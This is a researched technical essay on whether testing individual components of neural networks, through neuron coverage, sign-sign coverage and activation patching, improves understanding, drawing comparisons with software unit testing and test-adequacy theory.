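# Does testing individual components of a neural network improve understanding of how it works?

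## What a component, a test and a formal guarantee are

Component testing means examining one part of a trained neural network at a time to find out what that part does and how it affects the network's output. A network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training, and very little of it comes from instructions that a programmer wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that people specify how these models learn, but not what they learn. So researchers test the pieces of trained networks, much as a programmer tests a single function of an ordinary program. Most of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. The people who do it hope to understand networks better, and some also hope to be able to rely on them more. A test can help with one of these goals without helping with the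 other.

### How a network computes its output

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The last holds the output, for instance one score for each label the network can give. Everything in between is a hidden layer. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is only a small sum: it multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias), and puts the total through an activation function. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, work with the very common function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

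$$v = \max(0,\; b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots)$$

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs and three neurons in the first hidden layer, with weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1) and no biases. For the input (0, 1), the neurons' weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into activations of 1, 0 and 1. The next layer takes these activations as input and produces 3, 0 and 8. The largest score at the output layer determines the label.

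A network this small can be understood without testing. The weights (0, −2) show that, for every possible input, the middle neuron is active exactly when the second input is negative. A neuron ten layers up in a large network also has a formula, but that formula depends on all the layers below it. Katz and colleagues call manual reasoning about large networks impossible for this reason. Experiment is the obvious next step when reading the weights fails.

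### What counts as a component

A component is any part of a trained network whose output a researcher can read and change separately. The smallest component is the neuron. In image networks, a filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture, so its output is a map of activations. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the input is a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head is a component that carries information from one token's position to another's. Barez and colleagues write the state of a transformer after any layer as the sum of the initial encoding of the text and everything that each attention head and block of neurons has added since. A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution without changing the other terms in the sum, although later layers will then compute with a changed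 input.

Neurons are often awkward to test, although they look like the natural choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that becomes active for city names in one text and for dates, fragments of code or other proper names in others. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Testing the description "city names" on it will give a partial success and leave a lot of its activity unexplained.

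The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer may represent more things than it has neurons by letting them share. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model made by Anthropic, points to small artificial networks in which this demonstrably happens. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A single hidden number goes up by one when a text is in French and down by one when the text mentions a dog. A later neuron that keeps only the positive part recovers "French", and one that keeps only the negative part recovers "dog". The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the text looks like one with neither. If each property occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand texts, so rare properties can share a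 number with few errors.

A neuron can also respond to several properties when the layer has enough neurons to store each one separately. Shi and colleagues describe two properties stored in two neurons, along directions turned 45 degrees from the neurons' own axes. Each neuron responds to both properties, even though the layer keeps the two perfectly separate and turning the axes back recovers them. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Under either explanation, a description of one neuron can fail because the neuron was the wrong unit to describe.

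This is why many researchers now test features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately, which takes the list $h$ of a layer's activations, rewrites it as a much longer list $z$ that is nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

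Here $D$ is the part that does the rebuilding. The first term penalises bad rebuilding, the second penalises heavy use of the long list, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength, on the current input, of one fixed direction in the layer's activations, and that direction is the feature. A researcher can read the strength and change it by adding or subtracting the direction, so a feature qualifies as a component. It has a weaker standing than a neuron, though, because it is an estimate whose quality depends on the second network rather than a part of the original network.

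### Testing the code and testing what the network learned

Software engineers also write unit tests for machine-learning programs, which are easily confused with component tests. *Mock Deep Testing* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called KUnit that checks a program's data-preparation code and model-setup code separately, each against an automatically generated stand-in for the other. In one example, a program for predicting the selling price of trucks, the developer had forgotten to deal with missing values, and the error that training is supposed to reduce came out as "not a number". Running the data through a simple stand-in model gave the same result, which showed that the problem was in the data. When the real model was run on made-up data, the error swung up and down during training, a sign of a separate fault in the choice of training settings. Across 50 programs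 from Stack Overflow and GitHub, KUnit found 10 issues in data preparation and 53 in model design, such as output layers of the wrong shape or unsuitable learning rates.

Those tests are useful, but they don't check what the network learns. A program could pass all of them and still train a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Component tests examine the finished network by comparing what one component does, on chosen inputs or after a change, with an expectation somebody stated in advance.

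When a sorting function fails its unit test, the function is wrong, because everyone knows what sorting is. Nobody decided what an individual neuron in a trained network should do, so the expected result comes from a researcher's description of it. If a researcher calls a neuron a dog neuron and it stays at zero for a picture of a dog, the researcher was most likely mistaken. A failed component test is therefore evidence primarily against the description and only sometimes against the network, which makes such tests poor at finding bugs but useful as experiments.

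### Understanding, confidence and guarantee

Understanding here means the ability to predict correctly what a component or a network will do on new inputs, or after somebody changes it. This definition is narrower than the one in *Evaluating Explanations*, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also want an explanation to trace a step-by-step causal chain. They have a point, since a big enough lookup table could predict without explaining anything. But prediction is the part that an experimenter can score, and asking for predictions about changes to the network already rules out a good deal of rote matching. They also distinguish an explanation's fit to the data it was built on from its success on data that nobody had when they made it. Only success on the new data counts as understanding here.

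Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature more finely, into six levels. At the lowest level, the activations contain some trace of the feature. At intermediate levels, replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour, or intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the account predicts how changes it was not fitted to will affect the network's internals and its behaviour. Evidence for one level need not support another. For example, a person may be able to read a feature accurately from the activations even when the network doesn't use it.

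Confidence is how sure a person is. A persuasive picture raises confidence whether or not that confidence is well founded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall two research teams whose explanations of the same model both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms, so at least one team was more confident than its understanding justified.

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets the problem out as a yes-or-no question: given a condition on inputs and a condition that marks outputs as unsafe, is the network free of any input that meets the first and leads to an output that meets the second? Katz and colleagues, for example, proved for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system that it always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. No quantity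 of test flights could establish "always". On the other hand, the proof covers that property and no other. Nobody can write down mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, so no proof of correct cat recognition is on offer, only proofs of particular properties that somebody has managed to state. (Some authors use the word more loosely. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, also count statistical guarantees, which put an error bound on a claim where a proof is too hard to get.)

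An invented neuron shows how far these three things can come apart. Suppose it receives three numbers from earlier neurons, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each always between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\max(0,\; 2a + b - 4c).$$

Suppose also that $a$ measures parallel stripes, $b$ measures black-and-white contrast and $c$ measures blur, though nobody knows this yet. The neuron then responds roughly to sharp black-and-white stripes.

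A biologist runs a collection of wildlife photographs through the network, looks at the twenty with the highest activations, finds zebras in all of them and is certain that this is a zebra neuron. On more wildlife photographs she would predict quite well. On pictures from a supermarket she would expect zeros, and the barcodes would push the neuron close to its maximum. For those pictures she has confidence and no understanding. (So understanding, too, is relative to a range of inputs, even if people seldom say which.)

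Suppose an intern has seen five pictures and tentatively guesses that a component responds to sharp stripes. He writes down predictions for a hundred new pictures of all sorts, and nearly all the predictions are right. Until he checks the results, he understands the component but has hardly any confidence in his guess.

An engineer who doesn't know what $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for can still prove that the activation never exceeds 3 for any image, because the sum is largest when $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0. This guarantee would not help her predict the neuron's response to a single photograph. With a network too big for mental arithmetic, she would get the proof from a program, and if she distrusted the program, she could have a valid proof and still be unsure of the bound.

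### How the question arose

Sun and colleagues proposed in 2018 to adapt a testing standard from aviation software to neural networks, using rules about which neurons a set of tests must exercise. They wrote that such testing should help developers "find bugs, quantify network robustness and analyse its internal structures". For the last of these, they reported statistics by layer, for instance that most of the adversarial examples (inputs changed very slightly so that the network answers wrongly) turned up when they tested the middle layers. These statistics describe the inside of the network, but the paper contains no experiment on whether knowing them helps anyone predict what the network will do.

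By then, researchers who favour proof had already argued against relying on tests of any kind. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, argued that finding $n$ failing inputs shows that at least $n$ inputs fail, while security requires a guarantee that at most $n$ do. Huang and colleagues, including Sun, concede that testing takes less computation than verification and works on larger networks "at the price of provable guarantees", and that it can provide only confidence. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still opens with the point that a test checks one specific input rather than the whole set of admissible ones.

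Finite tests cannot guarantee how a network will behave on untested inputs, and this applies to component tests as much as to any others. A researcher who has recorded a neuron's activation on a million pictures still has no guarantee about the next one. The researcher may nevertheless have learned to predict it, which is how most empirical knowledge works. Barez and colleagues add that a good score on a finite test set does not establish which mechanism produced the behaviour, which is a reason to look inside the network. Tests of the whole network cannot show whether it detects cows or the grass around them unless someone includes a picture such as a cow on a beach. Tests of components might, but they also use finite sets of inputs, so experiments are needed to find out whether they improve prediction.

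Researchers test components in three main ways. They run a set of inputs through the network and record which components become active and how strongly. They measure how well a written description of what a component responds to predicts its activations on inputs that weren't used to write the description. They also intervene on a component by removing its output or replacing it with another value, then measure the effect on the network's answer.

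## What testing parts of ordinary software can show

All of these experiments resemble the unit test, in which a programmer runs one part of an ordinary program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. For example, the part might be a function that takes a month and a year and returns the number of days. Its specification is the calendar, in which February has 29 days in a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The programmer picks April 2023, February 2023, February 2024 and February 1900, and writes down the right answers, which are 30, 28, 29 and 28. Whatever decides whether a test has passed is called the oracle, and in this example it is a comparison with those four numbers.

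Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, treats the specification as a function $S$ and calls a program $P$ correct if $P(x) = S(x)$ for every input $x$ that $S$ covers. Each test checks this equation for one $x$. If the calendar function returns 29 for February 1900, it is wrong, and the programmer can guess that she forgot about century years. If all four answers are right, she knows that the function is right for those four months. But if she remembered that century years are special and forgot about multiples of 400, the function would pass all four tests and still make February 2000 a day too short.

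Testing every possible input can take too long. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and each took some tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input does prove correctness when the inputs are few. The calendar function has only 2,412 inputs for the years 1900 to 2100, and a computer could check them all against a trusted calendar almost instantly. Most interesting programs, like the multiplier, have too many inputs for this.

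Dijkstra proposed reasoning about a program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. He also noted that a large program is unlikely to be correct unless each of its parts is very likely to be correct. If each of $N$ parts is correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with probability roughly $p^N$. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

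### How much a run of passes is worth

A tester who can't prove that faults are absent can still show that failures are rare. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it will meet in use, and the tester draws $n$ inputs independently from that same population. The chance that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound on $p$, she looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

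$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large $n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

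Ten thousand passes therefore give a bound of 0.0003. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so ten thousand random multiplications would bound the failure rate of Dijkstra's circuit just as tightly as that of a much smaller one. But with a failure rate just under 0.0003, Dijkstra's circuit could still give more than five trillion wrong products.

A bound of one in a billion needs about three billion passes, which may be practical for a function that runs quickly. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which might be required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Three billion ten-hour tests, run one after another, would take over three million years. Butler and Finelli calculated a slightly different quantity, the expected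 time to the first failure of a system that only just meets the requirement. It is about 1.14 million years when one copy is tested, and 114 years when 10,000 copies are tested at once.

Butler and Finelli also checked some shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they turn up, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the fitted line implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. This depends on the versions failing independently, which can't be assumed. If each version failed on one input in a million, independence would mean that two or more failed together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite,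 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli themselves note an exception to this argument. If a system receives one input a month and testers can feed it ten a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. For fast systems with extreme requirements, the original conclusion seems right for practical purposes. Statistical testing can support moderate claims about the reliability of these systems, but not the claims regulators would most like to have.

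All this assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive, and for image networks they seldom are. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) say that people usually build image collections by choosing some categories and filling them with images from search engines or their own cameras. Adding more data does not fix a sample chosen this way. They cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that gave about as much information as a random sample of ten. One of their few exceptions is a set of all the X-rays from one hospital over a year, which can represent next year's X-rays at that hospital if little changes.

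The same caution applies to testing a description of a neuron. Ten thousand correct predictions on wildlife photographs would bound the error rate at 0.0003 only for wildlife photographs from the same source, not for photographs taken in a supermarket, where the imaginary "zebra neuron" responds to barcodes.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Passing tests on a part of a program is evidence about that part. Weyuker examined how far such evidence carries over to the whole program, and from the whole to its parts, by asking what properties any sensible rule for when to stop testing should have. She calls such a rule an adequacy criterion; an example is "stop when the tests have run every branch of the program". She states these properties as eight axioms, two of which concern parts and wholes.

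According to the antidecomposition axiom, there are programs for which a set of tests is adequate for the whole but not for some part of it. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine inside a program that only ever hands it sorted data. A temperature logger might work like this:

```
while a reading arrives:
    add (current time, reading) to the log
sort the log by time
print the log
```

Suppose a logger sorts entries that are already in order. Even if the sort did nothing, the logger would work and every test of the logger would pass. But if a colleague copied the routine into a program that merges logs from two machines, the merged entries could be left out of order.

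The anticomposition axiom is the converse: tests can be adequate for each part and inadequate for the parts put together. In Weyuker's own illustration no input can reach the untested path, but it is easy to write a program where a customer would reach it:

```
if the customer is a member:    price = price - 10
if the customer has a coupon:   price = price - 10
```

Suppose one line of a program takes 10 off the price for members, and another takes 10 off for anyone with a coupon. For an item that costs 15, a test using a member without a coupon correctly gives 5, as does a test using a non-member with a coupon. Together, the two tests run each line once and skip each line once. But a member with a coupon gets a price of −5. Each line meets its own specification, so no test of one line alone would expose the fault, which comes from combining them.

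Both axioms have the form "there exist programs such that ...", so they don't imply that well-tested parts usually fail when combined. They do mean that we can't infer that tests are adequate for the whole because they are adequate for the parts, or the reverse, without a further argument about how the parts interact. The same is true of neurons and a network, where there are many more interactions. Weyuker also showed that the two most common criteria, running every statement and running every branch, satisfy neither axiom. Under the branch criterion, for example, the two price tests are adequate for the whole calculation.

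### Modified condition/decision coverage

Coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of tests has exercised. The parts can be lines of code (statement coverage) or the outcomes of each yes-or-no choice (decision coverage). Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter because the tests must also show that each condition in a choice can change the outcome by itself.

Sun and colleagues explain it with the decision

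$$\big((a > 3) \text{ or } (b = 0)\big) \text{ and } (c \neq 4).$$

Four cases satisfy MC/DC:

| Case | $a > 3$ | $b = 0$ | $c \neq 4$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Cases 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition but lead to different decisions, so that condition affects the decision by itself. Cases 3 and 4 show the same for the second condition, and cases 1 and 4 for the third. Testing every combination would take eight cases.

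Cases 1 and 2 are enough to make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. But if the programmer left out $b = 0$, those two cases would still give the right results, and only case 4 would reveal the omission. MC/DC can also miss errors. If the programmer wrote $a > 3$ where the specification has $a \geq 3$, and the tester used 0 and 5 as values of $a$, all four cases would pass.

MC/DC matters most in aviation. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard DO-178B, developers had to test the most critical software in an aircraft until they reached full MC/DC. Sun and colleagues set out to adapt this rule to neural networks.

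### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Tests cannot find a fault in code that they never run, so low coverage is a bad sign, but it is much less clear that high coverage is a good one. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, took five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and the tests their developers had written. They drew 31,000 random suites from these tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured how well a suite detects faults by using mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

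Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared suites of equal size, using a rank correlation that is 1 when coverage and effectiveness put the suites in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With size held equal, the correlation for the date library Joda Time fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites and the kind of coverage. Correlations at fixed size were generally moderate when effectiveness was measured as the share of all mutants killed, and low when it was measured as the share killed among mutants in code the suite had run. Stricter kinds of coverage were barely better than statement coverage at predicting effectiveness.

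They advised developers to use coverage to find under-tested code, not as a target, and suggested that the aviation rule may add cost without improving quality. Their data support the advice better than the suggestion about the rule. Their random suites rarely came near the full coverage that the rule requires, and some earlier studies had found that the benefit appears only at very high levels of coverage. They also measured a related form of coverage rather than MC/DC itself.

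In the main reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. Developers don't set out to write exactly 100 tests. And because size and coverage rise together, holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with anything. They also argue that when a study measures only whether a suite catches one particular fault, and nearly every suite does, no measure of quality can correlate strongly with success. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect one fault in their data, so a random tenth of the tests catches it 91% of the time. This last objection has less force against the 2014 experiment, which scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

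Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They picked tests at random, keeping only those that covered something new, and compared them with an equal number of tests picked without that condition. On average, the tests chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the fault. However, when they cut a suite that caught a fault down to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. Coverage is a decent guide to which test to write next but a poor measure of a finished suite, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

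### What a neural component lacks

All of this work relies on the specification. Without the calendar, a tester couldn't tell that 28 days is the wrong answer for February 2000. A programmer has the specification before she writes the tests, and usually before she writes the function. For a neuron, there is only a description, which a researcher typically writes after seeing what activates it.

A software unit also has boundaries that someone chose. A sorting routine has a name, takes a list and returns a list, and the rest of the program interacts with it only in that way. When Sun and colleagues adapt MC/DC to neural networks, they let a "feature" be any set of neurons in a layer. These sets may overlap, and a layer of 100 neurons has more than $10^{30}$ of them. Coverage needs a new definition too, because a network does much the same arithmetic for every input, so a single image can run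 nearly all of its code. Researchers have therefore proposed counting active neurons instead of executed lines.

The word "fault" is hard to apply to part of a neural network. When a network fails to recognise a cow on a beach, every neuron in it has still computed its weighted sum correctly. Sun and colleagues count adversarial examples as bugs, but these are failures of the whole network, and finding one doesn't locate a defect in any particular neuron. Mutants don't solve this problem, because testers who use them assume that the original program is nearly correct and that small changes to it resemble real mistakes. Goldman and Tsotsos ask whether altering one weight is anything like failing to learn a feature of the world, and nobody has a good answer.

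## Measuring which neurons a test set activates

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) compared the share of code that test inputs run with the share of neurons they activate. They used fifteen networks built for tasks such as reading handwritten digits, steering a car and spotting malicious PDF files. For every network, ten random inputs ran all the Python code but strongly activated no more than a third of the neurons. In the three networks that classify general photographs, they strongly activated no more than 1.5%.

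Pei and colleagues call the share of neurons that a test set activates its neuron coverage. Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $\text{out}(n, x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula in their paper has "for all" in place of "for at least one", but their text makes the meaning clear.)

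The small network of Sun and colleagues shows how easy full coverage can be. Call the neurons in its first hidden layer $n_{2,1}$, $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{2,3}$, since the input counts as layer 1, and the neurons in the next layer $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,2}$ and $n_{3,3}$. The second set multiplies the activations of the first by these weights:

| | $n_{2,1}$ | $n_{2,2}$ | $n_{2,3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{3,1}$ | 2 | −7 | 1 |
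| $n_{3,2}$ | 3 | 6 | −5 |
| $n_{3,3}$ | −1 | 4 | 9 |

With a threshold of 0, the input (0, 1) activates four of these six neurons, all except $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{3,2}$. The input (0, −1) activates those two. Two inputs are enough for 100% neuron coverage of the hidden layers, but a tester who tried only these two would know very little about the network.

A higher threshold makes high coverage harder to reach. Pei and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.75, after rescaling outputs to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. At that threshold, the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-reading networks. But the choice of 0.75 is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it.

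### How strongly each neuron responds

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepGauge* to using one threshold for every neuron, because some neurons have large outputs that hardly vary, while others rarely rise above a small value. They also objected that the rescaling depends on the current input, so a score of 0.3 can mean different things for two pictures.

Their alternative uses each neuron's own history. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. They then divide that range into $k$ equal sections, $S_1^n$ to $S_k^n$, and ask how many sections the test inputs reach. This is $k$-multisection coverage:

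$$\mathrm{KMN}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \text{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

Neuron boundary coverage concerns outputs outside the training range. If test inputs push the neurons in a set $U$ above their highest training output, and those in a set $L$ below their lowest, then

$$\mathrm{NB}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}$$

Suppose a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 8 in training, $k$ is 4, and four test inputs give outputs of 1, 1.5, 7 and 9. The tests reach the first and last of the four sections, so multisection coverage for this neuron is 50%. The output of 9 covers the boundary region above 8. If the neuron uses ReLU, no test can cover the boundary region below 0, because its output is never negative. Ma and colleagues therefore also report $|U|/|N|$ alone, which they call strong neuron activation coverage.

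The MNIST test images covered 70.4% of the sections in a network called LeNet-4 when $k$ was 1,000, but only 9.1% of the boundary regions. Ma and colleagues then added 10,000 adversarial examples, trying four methods of generating them. The most effective method raised boundary coverage to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects, but warned that extra coverage might not reveal new ones.

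A calculation missing from the paper weakens this evidence. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so if a neuron responds to both sets in the same way, the image that activates it most has a one in seven chance of being a test image. Chance alone would therefore give a strong activation coverage of about 14.3%, and the measured figures were 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for the larger LeNet-5. Adding 10,000 more ordinary digits would raise the expected figure to 25%. The most effective adversarial examples raised coverage to 27.7% for LeNet-4 and 23.5% for LeNet-5, and the other three kinds raised it to at most 20.2%. So for these two networks, new ordinary digits might have raised coverage about as much as adversarial examples did.

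The calculation doesn't explain all the results. The smallest digit network, LeNet-1, started at 38.5%, far above chance. For ResNet-50, a large network for photographs, one kind of adversarial example raised the figure from 4.7% to 13.1%, a larger increase than doubling the number of images would readily explain.

### Sign-sign coverage

All these measures cover neurons one at a time. Sun and colleagues wanted to test whether one neuron affects another, so they adapted MC/DC, an aviation rule for testing whether each condition affects a decision. They treated a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions.

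They give a neuron the sign +1 on an input if ReLU leaves its weighted sum unchanged, and −1 if ReLU replaces the sum with zero. A sum of exactly 0 therefore counts as +1. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ cover the pair $(n_{k,i},\, n_{k+1,j})$ if

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{sign}(n_{k,i}, x_1) \neq \text{sign}(n_{k,i}, x_2),\\
&\text{sign}(n_{k,h}, x_1) = \text{sign}(n_{k,h}, x_2) \text{ for every } h \neq i,\\
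&\text{sign}(n_{k+1,j}, x_1) \neq \text{sign}(n_{k+1,j}, x_2).
\end{aligned}$$

So the first neuron must change sign, every other neuron in its layer must keep its sign, and the neuron in the next layer must change sign. Sign-sign coverage is the share of all such pairs that some two inputs in the test set cover:

$$M_{SS}(T) = \frac{|\{\text{pairs that some } x_1, x_2 \in T \text{ cover}\}|}{|\{\text{all pairs}\}|}$$

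Sign-sign coverage is much more demanding than neuron coverage. One of Sun and colleagues' networks has hidden layers of 97, 83 and 32 neurons, which makes 212 neurons but 10,707 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. They also prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, since a neuron that changes sign must have been active for one of the two inputs. Three other criteria replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value, and the tester decides what counts as large.

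To illustrate sign-sign coverage, they compare the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) in the small network. The weighted sums are:

| Neuron | Input (0.1, 0) | Input (0, −1) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{2,1}$ | 0.4 | −1 | changes |
| $n_{2,2}$ | 0 | 2 | stays |
| $n_{2,3}$ | −0.1 | −1 | stays |
| $n_{3,1}$ | 0.8 | −14 | changes |

Only $n_{2,1}$ changes sign in its layer, and $n_{3,1}$ changes sign in the next. The two inputs therefore cover the pair $(n_{2,1}, n_{3,1})$. According to Sun and colleagues, such coverage is evidence that the first neuron independently affects the second.

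### Which neuron caused the change?

The paper goes no further with this example, but its weights are enough to check which neuron was responsible. After ReLU, the activations in the first hidden layer go from (0.4, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0). The change in $n_{3,1}$ is the sum of each neuron's change multiplied by its weight:

$$\underbrace{2 \times (0 - 0.4)}_{n_{2,1}:\ -0.8} \;+\; \underbrace{(-7) \times (2 - 0)}_{n_{2,2}:\ -14} \;+\; \underbrace{1 \times (0 - 0)}_{n_{2,3}:\ 0} \;=\; -14.8$$

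Almost all of the change comes from $n_{2,2}$. We can see this by replacing one activation at a time, which is called activation patching. If we change only $n_{2,2}$ and leave $n_{2,1}$ at 0.4, $n_{3,1}$ falls to −13.2 and changes sign. If we change only $n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,1}$ falls to exactly 0, which still counts as +1. The criterion attributes the sign change to the wrong neuron because $n_{2,2}$ changed a lot in value but not in sign.

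If 0 counted as inactive instead of positive, changing $n_{2,1}$ alone would switch $n_{3,1}$ off. But $n_{2,2}$ would then have changed sign too, so the two inputs would not cover the pair.

Another example in the same paper illustrates sign-value coverage, where the later neuron must change greatly in value instead of changing sign. Between the inputs (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), $n_{2,1}$ is again the only neuron in its layer to change sign, and $n_{3,2}$ falls from 12 to 2.1. Sun and colleagues count the pair $(n_{2,1}, n_{3,2})$ as covered if the tester regards this fall as significant. But $n_{2,1}$ rose from 0 to 0.3 and its weight is 3, so it raised $n_{3,2}$ by 0.9. The fall came entirely from $n_{2,2}$, which lowered $n_{3,2}$ by 10.8.

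MC/DC doesn't have this problem because a condition in a program is either true or false, so if it stays true, nothing about it has changed. A neuron's activation can go from 0 to 2, or to 2,000, without changing sign.

A different pair of inputs does give good evidence that $n_{2,1}$ influences $n_{3,1}$. Between (0.3, −0.1) and (0.02, −0.1), $n_{2,1}$ goes from 1.1 to 0 and $n_{3,1}$ goes from 0.8 to −1.4, while $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{2,3}$ stay at 0.2 and 0. Sign-sign coverage gives the same credit for these two inputs as for the original two, so a reader can't tell which kind of evidence lies behind a covered pair.

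The 2019 journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, repeats the example unchanged and describes the criteria as the first to "capture and quantify the causal relationships in a DNN". That claim is too strong, because a criterion that can count a neuron as the cause of a decrease it counteracted does not reliably capture causal relationships.

### Generating inputs that raise coverage

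Ordinary test images leave many neurons and pairs uncovered, so the researchers also wrote programs to generate new inputs, mainly by gradient search or linear programming.

Pei and colleagues use gradient search. A gradient lists how much an output would change if each number in the input rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the picture. It starts with a picture to which several networks give the same label $c$. It then picks one network $j$ and a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet, and tries to increase

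$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$. The first two terms make network $j$ disagree with the others, and the third activates the new neuron. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms. At each step the program changes the picture slightly along the gradient, within limits that keep it realistic, such as changing only the brightness. It stops when the networks disagree.

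The program treats a disagreement between the networks as a sign of a mistake, so people don't have to label the new pictures. It can't expose a mistake that all the networks make. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, the program found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. In one, a driving network correctly turned left on the original picture but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

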